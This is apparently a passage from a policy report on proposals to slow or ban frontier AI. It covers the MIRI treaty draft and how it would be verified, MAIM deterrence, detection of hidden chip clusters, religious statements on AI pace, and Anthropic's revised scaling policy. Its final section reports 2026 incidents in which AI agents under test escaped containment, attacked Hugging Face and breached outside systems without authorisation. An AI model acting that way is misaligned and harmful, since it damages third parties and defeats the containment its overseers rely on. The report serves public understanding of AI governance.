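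If one country suspected another of a violation, it could ask for an explanation, which would be due within five days. It could also request a challenge inspection of a site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, up to 20 times a year. After a violation, the council could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "protective actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes on a data centre, and the others would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first.

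The treaty's weak point is its council, which acts only by consensus and at the start has only two members, the United States and China. Either country could therefore block a challenge inspection on its own territory or veto a finding that it had broken the rules. Routine inspections at declared sites would continue, and each government would still have its own intelligence services. But if the United States became convinced that China was hiding a training run, and China refused access, the United States would be left with diplomacy, its own sanctions and, as a last resort, an attack.

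Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their plan does not yet exist, and that the plan would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and harming industry. They justify these losses by the risk of human extinction, which they say many experts put at around 10%. That figure comes from surveys and personal judgements, and nobody has a way to measure the risk. But even if the true risk were a tenth of that, 1% would be far more than governments accept from nuclear power stations.

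### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A rival proposal relies on the threat of attack without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let a competitor build superintelligence. If the competitor succeeded, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone might die. Other states would therefore have reason to sabotage the project first, by using a cyberattack to corrupt a training run or, in the extreme case, by bombing the data centre. Each state expects this and so doesn't try to build superintelligence. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

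"Superintelligence Strategy" dismisses a voluntary moratorium. It argues that military planners want the same capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The MIRI draft, published eight months later, addresses both points by relying on inspectors and force instead of goodwill.

Deterrence has the practical advantage of needing no signed agreement. In the race game from the opening section, a credible threat of sabotage removes much of the payoff of 4 for racing alone. But MAIM has no numerical threshold, like 10²⁴, for when a government has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues count defining such thresholds and watching rivals' projects among the "wicked" problems that have no final solution. A government that misjudged an ordinary training run could start a war over it. The strategy also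 encourages states to compete in chips, drones and military AI below the danger line, so it would not slow most development.

*Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence as a promising way to avoid a race, though one that would slow AI rather than stop it permanently. It also warns that deterrence could become more dangerous over time. If companies made their systems very hard to hack, as governments otherwise want, the only credible threat left would be a missile strike. MAIM therefore depends on data centres remaining somewhat vulnerable. MIRI's inspectors would give governments a step to take between suspicion and attack, but the council's vetoes make this a weaker safeguard than it appears.

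Alexandr Wang, one of the strategy's three authors, is now Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 he warned that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity might lose control of it, Common Dreams reported. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not promised any slowdown at Meta. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated a deal with China. Such a deal would depend on each government being able to detect anything the other hid.

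### Finding a hidden cluster

How quickly a secret cluster of chips could break a compute cap depends on its size:

time to reach the cap = cap ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak of an H100, and the run achieves 40% of that. On 16 chips, a run of 10²⁴ operations would then take 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years. On 10,000 chips, it would take about three days. Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 50% utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed.

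| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation | Estimate by Scher and colleagues | Their target for registering such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |

Each target falls at or just before the point when a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run, so inspectors who met the targets would usually arrive in time. The targets do not quite match the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 chips, while the schedule allows two years for the smallest.

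The cap also serves as an early warning, since a training run that reaches it would not necessarily produce a dangerous system. A secret site with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives other governments months to notice it.

Several methods of detection would have to work together, since each misses something.

Chip tracking covers the widest range of cluster sizes. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory. Makers and distributors already have sales records, and American export licences identify some end users, but no international register exists. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software that helps customers locate their chips. Chips that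 have already disappeared are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Anyone who gathered 100,000 of them in one place could reach the cap in about seven hours.

Satellite images and electricity data would help to find a site of that size. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, as well as a substation and large cooling equipment. Governments already have the satellites, and private researchers such as Epoch AI map large data centres partly from images that anyone can buy. The method might not work for a site with 1,000 chips, and it would not work for one with 16, which draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than a home charger for an electric car.

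Inspectors could then visit a suspicious building to check for racks of AI chips. Nuclear inspections show that this can work on a large scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has placed over 23,000 seals on equipment and material. No similar inspectorate exists for AI chips. The European Commission's evaluators can examine a company's model and the infrastructure that hosts it, but only to enforce EU law, and they do not search for undeclared hardware.

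Inspectors could not tell what chips were doing just by counting them, because the same chip can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. A crude remedy, available now, is to allow only slow cables between chips, since large-scale training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. A more precise remedy would be for chips to keep tamper-proof records of their work. The owner would declare each job, and inspectors would rerun a sample to see whether the results matched. Researchers estimated in 2024 that chip security good enough to resist a government would take two to five years to develop, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, found that states could eventually check each other by six largely independent methods, but that engineers had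 yet to build or properly test many of the tools.

The last method is whistleblowing. A large secret project needs engineers, electricians and managers, and some of them may be frightened of what they are building. California already protects employees of AI developers who report dangers, and the EU protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Neither protection would help a Chinese engineer who exposed a Chinese state project, or an American who exposed a classified one. MIRI's draft therefore obliges governments to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This is sensible, though whistleblowers would first have to leave their country.

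The two governments could probably find most large data centres within weeks using satellites, sales records and spies. They could not yet be sure of finding a cluster of a few hundred chips. The research ban would be even harder to check because, as Scher and colleagues concede, a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI.

### Objections to a ban

Critics often say that nobody can ban superintelligence because nobody can define it. This is partly true of the MIRI draft, which defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No laboratory could test for that and report the result. But the draft hardly relies on the definition. It presumes that anyone who trains above the cap without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector only needs to count operations. A drawback is that the cap also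 stops harmless models. The objection applies more strongly to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has no threshold. A legislature would have to add one before a court could apply the ban.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem for any compute cap. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued for three years, developers could get the results that now take 10²⁴ FLOP with about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, one twenty-seventh as much. A legal, unmonitored set of 16 chips could do that in 67 days instead of five years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven on its own.

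Governments could lower the cap each year, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their proposed research ban is meant to avoid this. It would probably slow progress a great deal, since most researchers obey the law and need salaries and large computers. It would not stop progress entirely, and inspectors would have to find smaller clusters after each discovery. Such a treaty could plausibly hold for some years, but it is much less likely to hold for the decades that MIRI thinks may be necessary.

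A related worry is that AI would leap forward when a pause ended. If chip makers doubled the world's stock of AI chips every year during a five-year pause, developers could train with 32 times as much compute when it ended. Society would then face years of change within months. Governments could prevent this by raising the cap in steps, and the MIRI draft lets the council limit chip production. These measures only help if the pause ends as planned. If the treaty collapsed, a country with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The treaty requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, but a government could withdraw without giving it. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which might lengthen that month to a decade, but decided that the world would lose too much useful AI.

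They argue that waiting would make enforcement more intrusive. Once a laboratory has trained a dangerous model, controlling training is no longer enough, because anyone with the model and some chips can run it. Inspectors would then have to watch how people use AI everywhere, instead of watching a few thousand data centres.

The draft is already intrusive enough to worry people who care about civil liberties, because governments would track chips, question scientists and forbid some publications. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence that it could control, and perhaps one to ten people would then hold unrivalled power. This is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would see it as accepting certain surveillance to prevent a speculative danger. The draft also gives other countries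 little influence, since the council of two could amend the treaty by itself and India or Brazil could only make recommendations. Governments that already complain of exclusion from decisions about AI would have good reason to object.

### Opponents within civil society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had criticised the 2023 letter, made the fullest case against this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, courts and factories take a long time to reorganise around a new tool. They think this delay gives people time to correct mistakes. They also think that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations makes society more fragile, and would rather build resilience through measures such as stronger cyber defences and better monitoring of accidents.

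Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are much easier to carry out than to defend against. In computer security, defenders may win eventually, but there could be a dangerous period before they have repaired old systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that adoption is slow, but their argument is weaker for AI that does AI research, since a laboratory can use its own models without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt them. If they are right that such research will also run into practical limits, though, a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would mean giving up better medical and scientific tools to prevent something that was not about to happen.

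Advocates of open-source AI object for other reasons. They want developers to publish model weights so that anyone can inspect, adapt and run them, and they argued in a 2023 statement organised by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that openness makes AI safer. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep the open models they have and retrain them a little, but nobody could publish a stronger general-purpose one. Small companies and universities would have to keep relying on the models that existed when the treaty began. Supporters of a ban reply, correctly, that nobody can recall published weights if they turn out to be dangerous. The open-source side is also right that a handful of companies would keep the strongest models to themselves.

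Others reject the campaign's premise. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence was not coming. "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists," she said in the post, which Common Dreams quoted. Governments and employers can already use AI for mass surveillance and worker monitoring. People who share her view have little reason to welcome a treaty that would put the US and Chinese governments in charge of the world's AI chips.

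## What religious leaders ask for, 2020 to 2026

Religious leaders addressed the pace of AI development later than campaigners did. Their early statements dealt with what people should use AI for and who should answer for the harm. Pope Leo XIV took up speed in May 2026, in a letter to the whole Catholic Church. Journalists soon counted him among those who want AI companies to slow down, but the letter only partly supports that reading.

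### From the Rome Call to Antiqua et Nova

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics think tank, signed the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian innovation ministry. Signatories accept six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security with privacy. A company could follow all six and still train a larger model every few months. The academy set up no inspections or penalties. The Call did not prohibit Microsoft's investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI in January 2023, which did much to speed up frontier development.

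Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the same month. In July 2024, leaders from eleven religions, including Buddhists and Hindus, endorsed the Call in Hiroshima, which the organisers chose because of the atomic bombing there. Agreement across so many faiths is unusual, but it was easier to reach because the Call contains no request to slow AI development.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture, followed in January 2025. Most of it concerns the difference between human and machine intelligence, and the effects of AI on schools, hospitals, work and war. It says the fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival deserves serious attention, but does not call for limits on development in response.

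### What Leo XIV wrote about speed

Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026 and presented it ten days later. An encyclical is a papal letter that sets out Church teaching, and it carries more authority than a note from Vatican departments such as *Antiqua et Nova*. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* treats this greater authority as the main change from the earlier note. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's department for human development, took part in the launch. Czerny called the pace of the technology unparalleled, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

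Three paragraphs of the encyclical concern pace. In paragraph 106, Leo defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" and asks for legal frameworks and independent oversight. Slower adoption is different from slower development. For example, a school that waits a year to let software mark essays does not affect when OpenAI or DeepSeek trains its next model.

Paragraph 107 is broader. Leo wants politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". "Everything" can reasonably include the capability of frontier models, and a government that could not hold back a laboratory would hardly fit his description. But he asks only that politicians be able to slow things down, and does not say that they should start with frontier training, at what level of capability they should act, or for how long.

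In paragraph 110 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV calls for "disarming" AI, which means ending the race for dominance. Explaining the word at the encyclical's launch, he said AI must be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*). He compared this to nuclear disarmament, for which the Church has long worked, but also said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone. A country can give up its nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, so disarmament in this sense does not require anyone to stop building capable AI systems. In the same address, he told his listeners not to fear AI.

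Ending the race would probably still slow development, because rivalry is one of the main reasons for the speed. The 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a change of attitude could help. For two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, reducing enmity by a quarter from its maximum would cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 33%. In these terms, Leo is trying to change what the competitors want, while most of the other proposals try to change the penalty for racing. But the model assumes that both sides feel the same enmity, so its result doesn't apply to a country that has stopped minding who wins while its rival still does.

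Some press summaries went further than paragraph 106. In late September, Associated Press' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* reported that Leo had called in his encyclical for "robust regulation" and a slowdown of the technology. The agency's summaries were inconsistent. Its May report, *Pope demands regulation of artificial intelligence in sweeping manifesto* (2026), mentioned only regulation. Its summary at the end of October mentioned little else, adding that developers should work for the common good and not for profit. In the Jesuit magazine *America*, Wysocki's *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* (2026) went further than the agency and presented Leo as an early voice for a pause, four days after Amodei's essay had put the subject in the news.

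Describing Leo's position as a call for a "slowdown" is defensible based on paragraphs 107 and 110, but it is wrong as a summary of paragraph 106, even though he uses the words "slower pace" there. "Pause" is harder to defend because, in his paragraphs on speed, Leo specifies no capability level at which to stop and no date or condition for starting again.

### Why the Pope thinks speed is a moral question

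Leo bases his reasoning on two principles of Catholic social teaching. One is the common good, which means the conditions that let every person and group in a society flourish. At the launch, Leo quoted Paul VI, who wrote that true development concerns "each man and the whole man". Leo took "each" to mean that nobody may be left at the margins of the digital transformation. By this standard, a new system that raises average income but shuts some people out of health care or jobs does not serve the common good, even if the total gains exceed the losses.

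This view conflicts with the case for speed, whose supporters add up the lives that earlier cures would save. Someone who holds Leo's view can accept that total and still object to a rollout that sacrifices identifiable people to achieve it. But the same principle is also a reason not to delay, because a patient who dies while regulators consider a diagnostic tool has been left at the margins too. Leo himself spoke of scientists whose technologies could relieve "immense suffering". The best answer is probably for independent overseers to treat uses differently, so that a tool that finds tumours and an algorithm that refuses insurance claims need not wait equally long.

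The second principle is subsidiarity, which Pius XI set out in 1931. It holds that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself, but should help when the smaller one cannot cope. Parents, schools, unions and towns can decide a good deal about AI in their own affairs, but only if they have time to learn what it does. When a few companies change the technology every few months, those groups can only react to the companies' decisions. Slower adoption lets them make some of the decisions themselves.

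Subsidiarity also assigns larger institutions the tasks that smaller ones cannot do, and no town or small country can end an AI race between the United States and China. Catholics who favour free markets often cite the same principle against regulation, because the state is also a large institution. Their objection has some weight against detailed rules on how a parish school uses a chatbot, but much less against rules for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because Pius XI wanted to protect small communities.

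### The Rome Declaration

Nobel laureates, scientists, former heads of state and clergy, rather than the Pope, made the clearest demand for slower AI development to come out of a Vatican venue. The Vatican hosted them on 14 and 15 July 2026 at Borgo Laudato si', on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo. They signed a declaration on Rome's Capitoline Hill the next day, according to CADE Project's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026).

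The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) calls on governments, companies and international organisations to enable a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", using shared mechanisms such as verification and internal and external evaluations. Unlike paragraph 106, this call is plainly about development. Because the slowdown would be coordinated, the declaration asks nobody to slow down alone and take the worst payoff in the race game.

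They also say that no organisation should start fully automated recursive self-improvement, and no government should permit it, "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". This is more specific than anything Leo has said, but a company could satisfy it quite easily. A laboratory could say that its research is not fully automated because a person approves each experiment, or that it has the means to halt its systems because it has an off-switch. The declaration appoints nobody to test whether the switch works, and the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer suggest that companies can be wrong about how well they contain their models.

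Pope Leo did not issue the Rome Declaration and Catholics are not bound by it, though some reports did not clearly distinguish it from Church teaching. Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026) reports that about 200 people, including Catholic prelates, adopted it, and that a foundation headed by Cardinal Silvano Tomasi, a retired Vatican diplomat, helped organise the meeting. Cardinal Baldassare Reina, who runs the diocese of Rome on the Pope's behalf, praised the declaration for keeping machines out of decisions on which humanity's survival depends. The signatories quote Leo's phrase about an "unarmed and disarming peace" and support efforts in the spirit of his encyclical.

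### The Pope, the President and the scientists

On 28 September 2026, on the flight home from France, a journalist asked Pope Leo what the United States and China should do to prevent an AI catastrophe. Leo answered that the experts' concerns were not "fake news" and said, "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen." President Trump has called concerns about AI going rogue a "hoax".

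The remark contradicted the President openly but mildly. Leo said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, and he called himself "relatively optimistic". He asked political leaders, AI companies and civil groups to "sit down and talk". He and Trump disagree over whether the danger is real and whether governments should regulate AI. Leo proposed no figure or rule for how fast American companies should train their next models, but he objected to treating AI as a matter of "who gets there first", which is close to the opposite of Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins".

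Trump and the Pope had already quarrelled over the war in Iran and over migration, which makes it easier for Trump's supporters, including Catholics, to treat the Pope's view of AI as another political disagreement.

A month later Leo met some of the people who want a ban. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and the *Statement on Superintelligence*, held a meeting at the Vatican on 30 October with the Pontifical Academy for Life. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Stuart Russell told participants that the leading developers admit there is a high probability that everyone on Earth will die if they succeed in building superhuman machines. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the Vatican's moral leadership could help put AI on a better path.

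Leo gave them five considerations, which Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes:

- The future of AI "is not pre-determined".
- Machines "are tools, not persons", so nobody should grant them rights or legal personhood.
- People must never delegate certain decisions, above all those over life, freedom and the use of force.
- Intelligent technologies must serve the common good.
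- The ethical principles are largely known, and what is missing is institutions that can put them into practice.

Valledaostaglocal's *Mai delegare all'intelligenza artificiale la decisione di togliere una vita umana* (2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV said speed is not the measure of progress and that treating AI as a race to win risks forgetting the people left behind. He added that a reliable system that continues to serve people is preferable to an extremely powerful one whose consequences are hard to predict and control. In earlier remarks carried by TGCOM24's *Papa Leone XIV*, he said the speed of innovation raises the question of whether people will still be able to control these machines.

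Leo's preference for reliability over power goes further than paragraph 106, because laboratories choose between the two when they decide what to train, long before a hospital decides what to buy. This is the closest he has come to Amodei's position, but none of the five considerations is a pause or a ban, and he did not endorse his hosts' prohibition.

He treated the fifth as the most urgent. The Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reports that he asked for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. A remedy can help someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a job, but it is of little use against a disaster on the scale that Russell described, because somebody would have to stop the project beforehand. Leo did not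 say who should have the power to do that.

### Other churches and faiths

Most other religious bodies have addressed how AI is used, not how fast it is developed. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution in June 2023 that rejected both "uncritical embrace" and "fearful rejection" of AI. Delegates asked political and industry leaders to develop and regulate it with care, but proposed no limit on its capability. Resolutions do not bind Southern Baptist churches, which govern themselves.

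In the same month, the central committee of the World Council of Churches, whose members include most Orthodox churches as well as Anglican, Lutheran and Methodist ones, issued a statement on the "unregulated development" of AI. The committee asked governments to regulate development but did not say that it should be slower.

In May 2025 the American evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who had both supported Trump, wrote him an open letter. They wanted the country to develop powerful AI tools rapidly, to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but not to build autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody knows how to control. A supporter of the American action plan and a signatory of the *Statement on Superintelligence* could each accept half of this position. But the same training run may produce both kinds of AI. A general-purpose model that is good at designing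 drugs is also likely to be better at planning and writing code, so regulators would have to find a line between the two kinds of AI that developers could follow in practice.

Other religious groups have focused mainly on religious practice and on weapons. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism approved a ruling on autonomous machines that deals with liability and with whether a machine can perform religious duties. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues Islamic legal opinions, held a conference in August 2025 on preparing muftis for the age of AI. Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist movement that began in Japan, campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons. The Hindu representatives at Hiroshima endorsed the Rome Call's six principles, which do not address the pace of development.

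| Statement | Main subject | Position on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Call, 2020 | Design and use | None |
| Southern Baptist Convention, 2023 | Development and use | None; asks for care |
| World Council of Churches, 2023 | Development | None; asks for regulation |
| *Antiqua et Nova*, 2025 | Mostly use | No limit |
| Moore and Rodriguez, 2025 | Development | Fast for tools; no uncontrollable systems smarter than people |
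| *Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026 | Use and development | Slower adoption; politics able to slow things down; an end to the race |
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026 | Development | Coordinated slowdown |

Some religious figures have joined the campaign for a ban. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. They signed for themselves or their organisations, and Benanti's signature does not commit the Pope.

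Other believers oppose a slowdown. Vice President Vance, a Catholic, told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that the Church was better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership on AI. But when asked about a pause, he worried that China would not take one and that Americans would end up subject to Chinese AI. He therefore rejects the policy that paragraph 107 might require, for the same reason that most governments race to develop AI.

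In lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, the investor Peter Thiel, a Christian, argued that the Antichrist would win power by promising to protect people from technological disaster, and he gave Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example of the type, according to recordings that the *Washington Post* obtained. Thiel has money in AI companies, but civil libertarians share his underlying worry that a body strong enough to stop AI everywhere could also oppress people everywhere. The same objection applies to Leo's call for "effective international institutions". Leo can partly answer it with the principle of subsidiarity, under which a world body would have authority only over what nations cannot manage separately, though someone would still have to keep it within those limits.

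### How a religious position is enforced

A pope cannot fine OpenAI. Religious bodies mostly depend on persuading other people to use power that they have.

#### Teaching and public opinion

Catholic law obliges the Church's roughly 1.4 billion members to give serious assent to a pope's teaching on faith and morals, but the obligation is weaker when he applies a principle to a practical question. Leo writes in the encyclical, as quoted by 24 Chasa, that on many concrete questions the Church does not claim to offer a final opinion and encourages honest debate among experts. A Catholic engineer who works on a frontier model is therefore not disobeying the Church. The encyclical may still give an engineer with doubts a reason to leave or speak up, which could matter because a few thousand people do the industry's most important work.

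Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment, *Laudato Si'*, is the best evidence of how far such teaching reaches. In a survey by Yale and George Mason universities a few months after it appeared in 2015, 35% of American Catholics said the Pope had influenced their views on global warming. That figure is self-reported. Nan Li and colleagues compared surveys from before and after publication and found no general rise in concern. Conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical tended to find the Pope less credible on the subject. Such teaching also depends on bishops to pass it on, and a later study of more than 12,000 columns by American bishops found that fewer than 1% mentioned climate change. Leo can expect much the same reception if AI becomes as partisan as climate, which his dispute with Trump makes more likely.

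#### Diplomacy

The Holy See, the Church's central government, is a legal person in international law and has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states. It is an observer at the United Nations and has no vote in the General Assembly. Its diplomats can raise AI with governments, as they did at the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, who runs Vatican diplomacy, signed the greeting to the summit, which the Vatican published as *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026).

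The Holy See has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons for years and is a full party to the convention under which states discuss them. In his October speech, Pope Leo XIV urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to act on banning such weapons, Mediafax's *Papa Leon al XIV-lea, avertisment privind inteligența artificială* reported. The talks began in 2014 and had not produced a treaty when he spoke. The convention works by consensus, so one military power can block a ban that most members want.

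The nuclear precedent Leo invokes is similar. The Holy See was among the first to ratify the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Religious diplomacy helped to persuade countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up. On AI, the countries that would have to give something up are the United States and China, and the Holy See has no formal diplomatic relations with Beijing.

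#### Investment and purchasing

Religious investors can put proposals to a company's shareholders. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, an order of nuns in New York, used one in 2019 to ask Amazon to stop selling facial-recognition software to governments unless its board found that the software did not endanger civil rights. Amazon tried to keep the proposal off the ballot, but the US securities regulator refused to let it. The proposal won about 2% of the vote. A year later Amazon suspended police use of the software. The nuns had helped to make the issue public, but the protests then under way over the killing of George Floyd are a much more likely cause.

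The same method would be weak against the leading AI developers. Founders control most of the votes at Meta and Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic had not sold shares to the public by the end of September 2026, so outside investors had no annual meeting at which to challenge them. If they listed, investors would have such a meeting, but a congregation with a small holding would still need large investment funds to vote with it.

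Catholic organisations also run more than 5,000 hospitals and about 150,000 primary and secondary schools. They could refuse to buy AI from developers that do not allow independent testing, which would make part of the encyclical a condition of sale. This would suit paragraph 106 well, because purchasers directly control the pace of adoption. The effect on frontier training would depend on how much revenue a developer would lose, and a company with rich investors might accept the loss.

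#### Lawmakers and voters

Leo can appeal to politicians who share his faith. In August 2026 he received members of the International Catholic Legislators Network, whose annual meeting had the theme "Human Dignity and Artificial Intelligence: Challenges, Chances and Control" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*). Such legislators can write an encyclical's principles into a bill, but they first need specific proposals. About a fifth of American adults are Catholic, and they are divided between the parties, so neither party can count on winning or losing them over AI. White evangelicals, about four-fifths of whom voted for Trump in 2024, have more influence on his administration. A demand from their pastors for limits on AI would hurt him more politically than the same demand from the Pope.

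#### What has changed so far

The clearest legal result is a Vatican City decree that has been in force since January 2025. It restricts how the state's offices may use AI and bans some uses, such as systems that manipulate or discriminate against people. The Pope can enforce it because he is the sovereign there. Nobody trains frontier models in Vatican City, so the decree affects only the adoption of AI.

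There is little evidence that religious appeals have changed how companies act. IBM withdrew from general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, less than four months after signing the Rome Call, but its chief executive attributed the decision to racial injustice in policing. Anthropic sent a co-founder to the launch of the encyclical and called for pacing AI development less than four months later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, bases that call on how fast AI is advancing, which had worried the company long before Leo became pope. The Vatican may have lent respectability to a view Anthropic already held.

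The Vatican had not yet settled on a policy of its own by the end of October 2026. Leo had set up a commission on AI in May, which brings together Vatican departments and academies and first met on 17 June, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026). Leo told journalists that its first job was to coordinate how the Vatican uses AI, according to OSV News' *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026), but outsiders had since approached it about the wider danger. At the October meeting, Cardinal Czerny, its president, asked "Who should do what?" and said he wanted to move from words and ideas to possible policies, according to Vatican News' *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana*.

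## The incidents of summer 2026 and the companies' own slowdowns

Anthropic, the AI developer best known for its caution, gave up its firmest promise to slow down on 24 February 2026, three months before Leo's encyclical. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a British research institute. The third version of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) dropped that commitment. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

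Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. This is the reasoning of the race game. But if every developer made its pause depend on having a lead, nobody would pause in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect leaders to cut safety.

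In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some asked why any other laboratory should now make such a commitment. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, its fifth version in less than five months.

### Agents that got out of their tests

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little supervision.) Roughly 1,200 agents left their closed test environment and hundreds of them joined the attack, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

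On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. Agents under test or in training also reached the Australian Medicare portal without authorisation. Holland & Knight call the Hugging Face attack the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. Some of Anthropic's cases were earlier, so it was probably not the first to occur.

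These incidents caused little damage, but they showed that two leading developers could not reliably contain their unreleased models. They also exposed a weakness in any promise to stop when something goes wrong, because OpenAI could not respond to the attack as its own until a week after it ended.

### The employees' letter

In June, before the attack, Anthropic argued that its models were increasingly able to design their successors. It said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. On 28 July, eight days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, employees of the leading companies took up the idea in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

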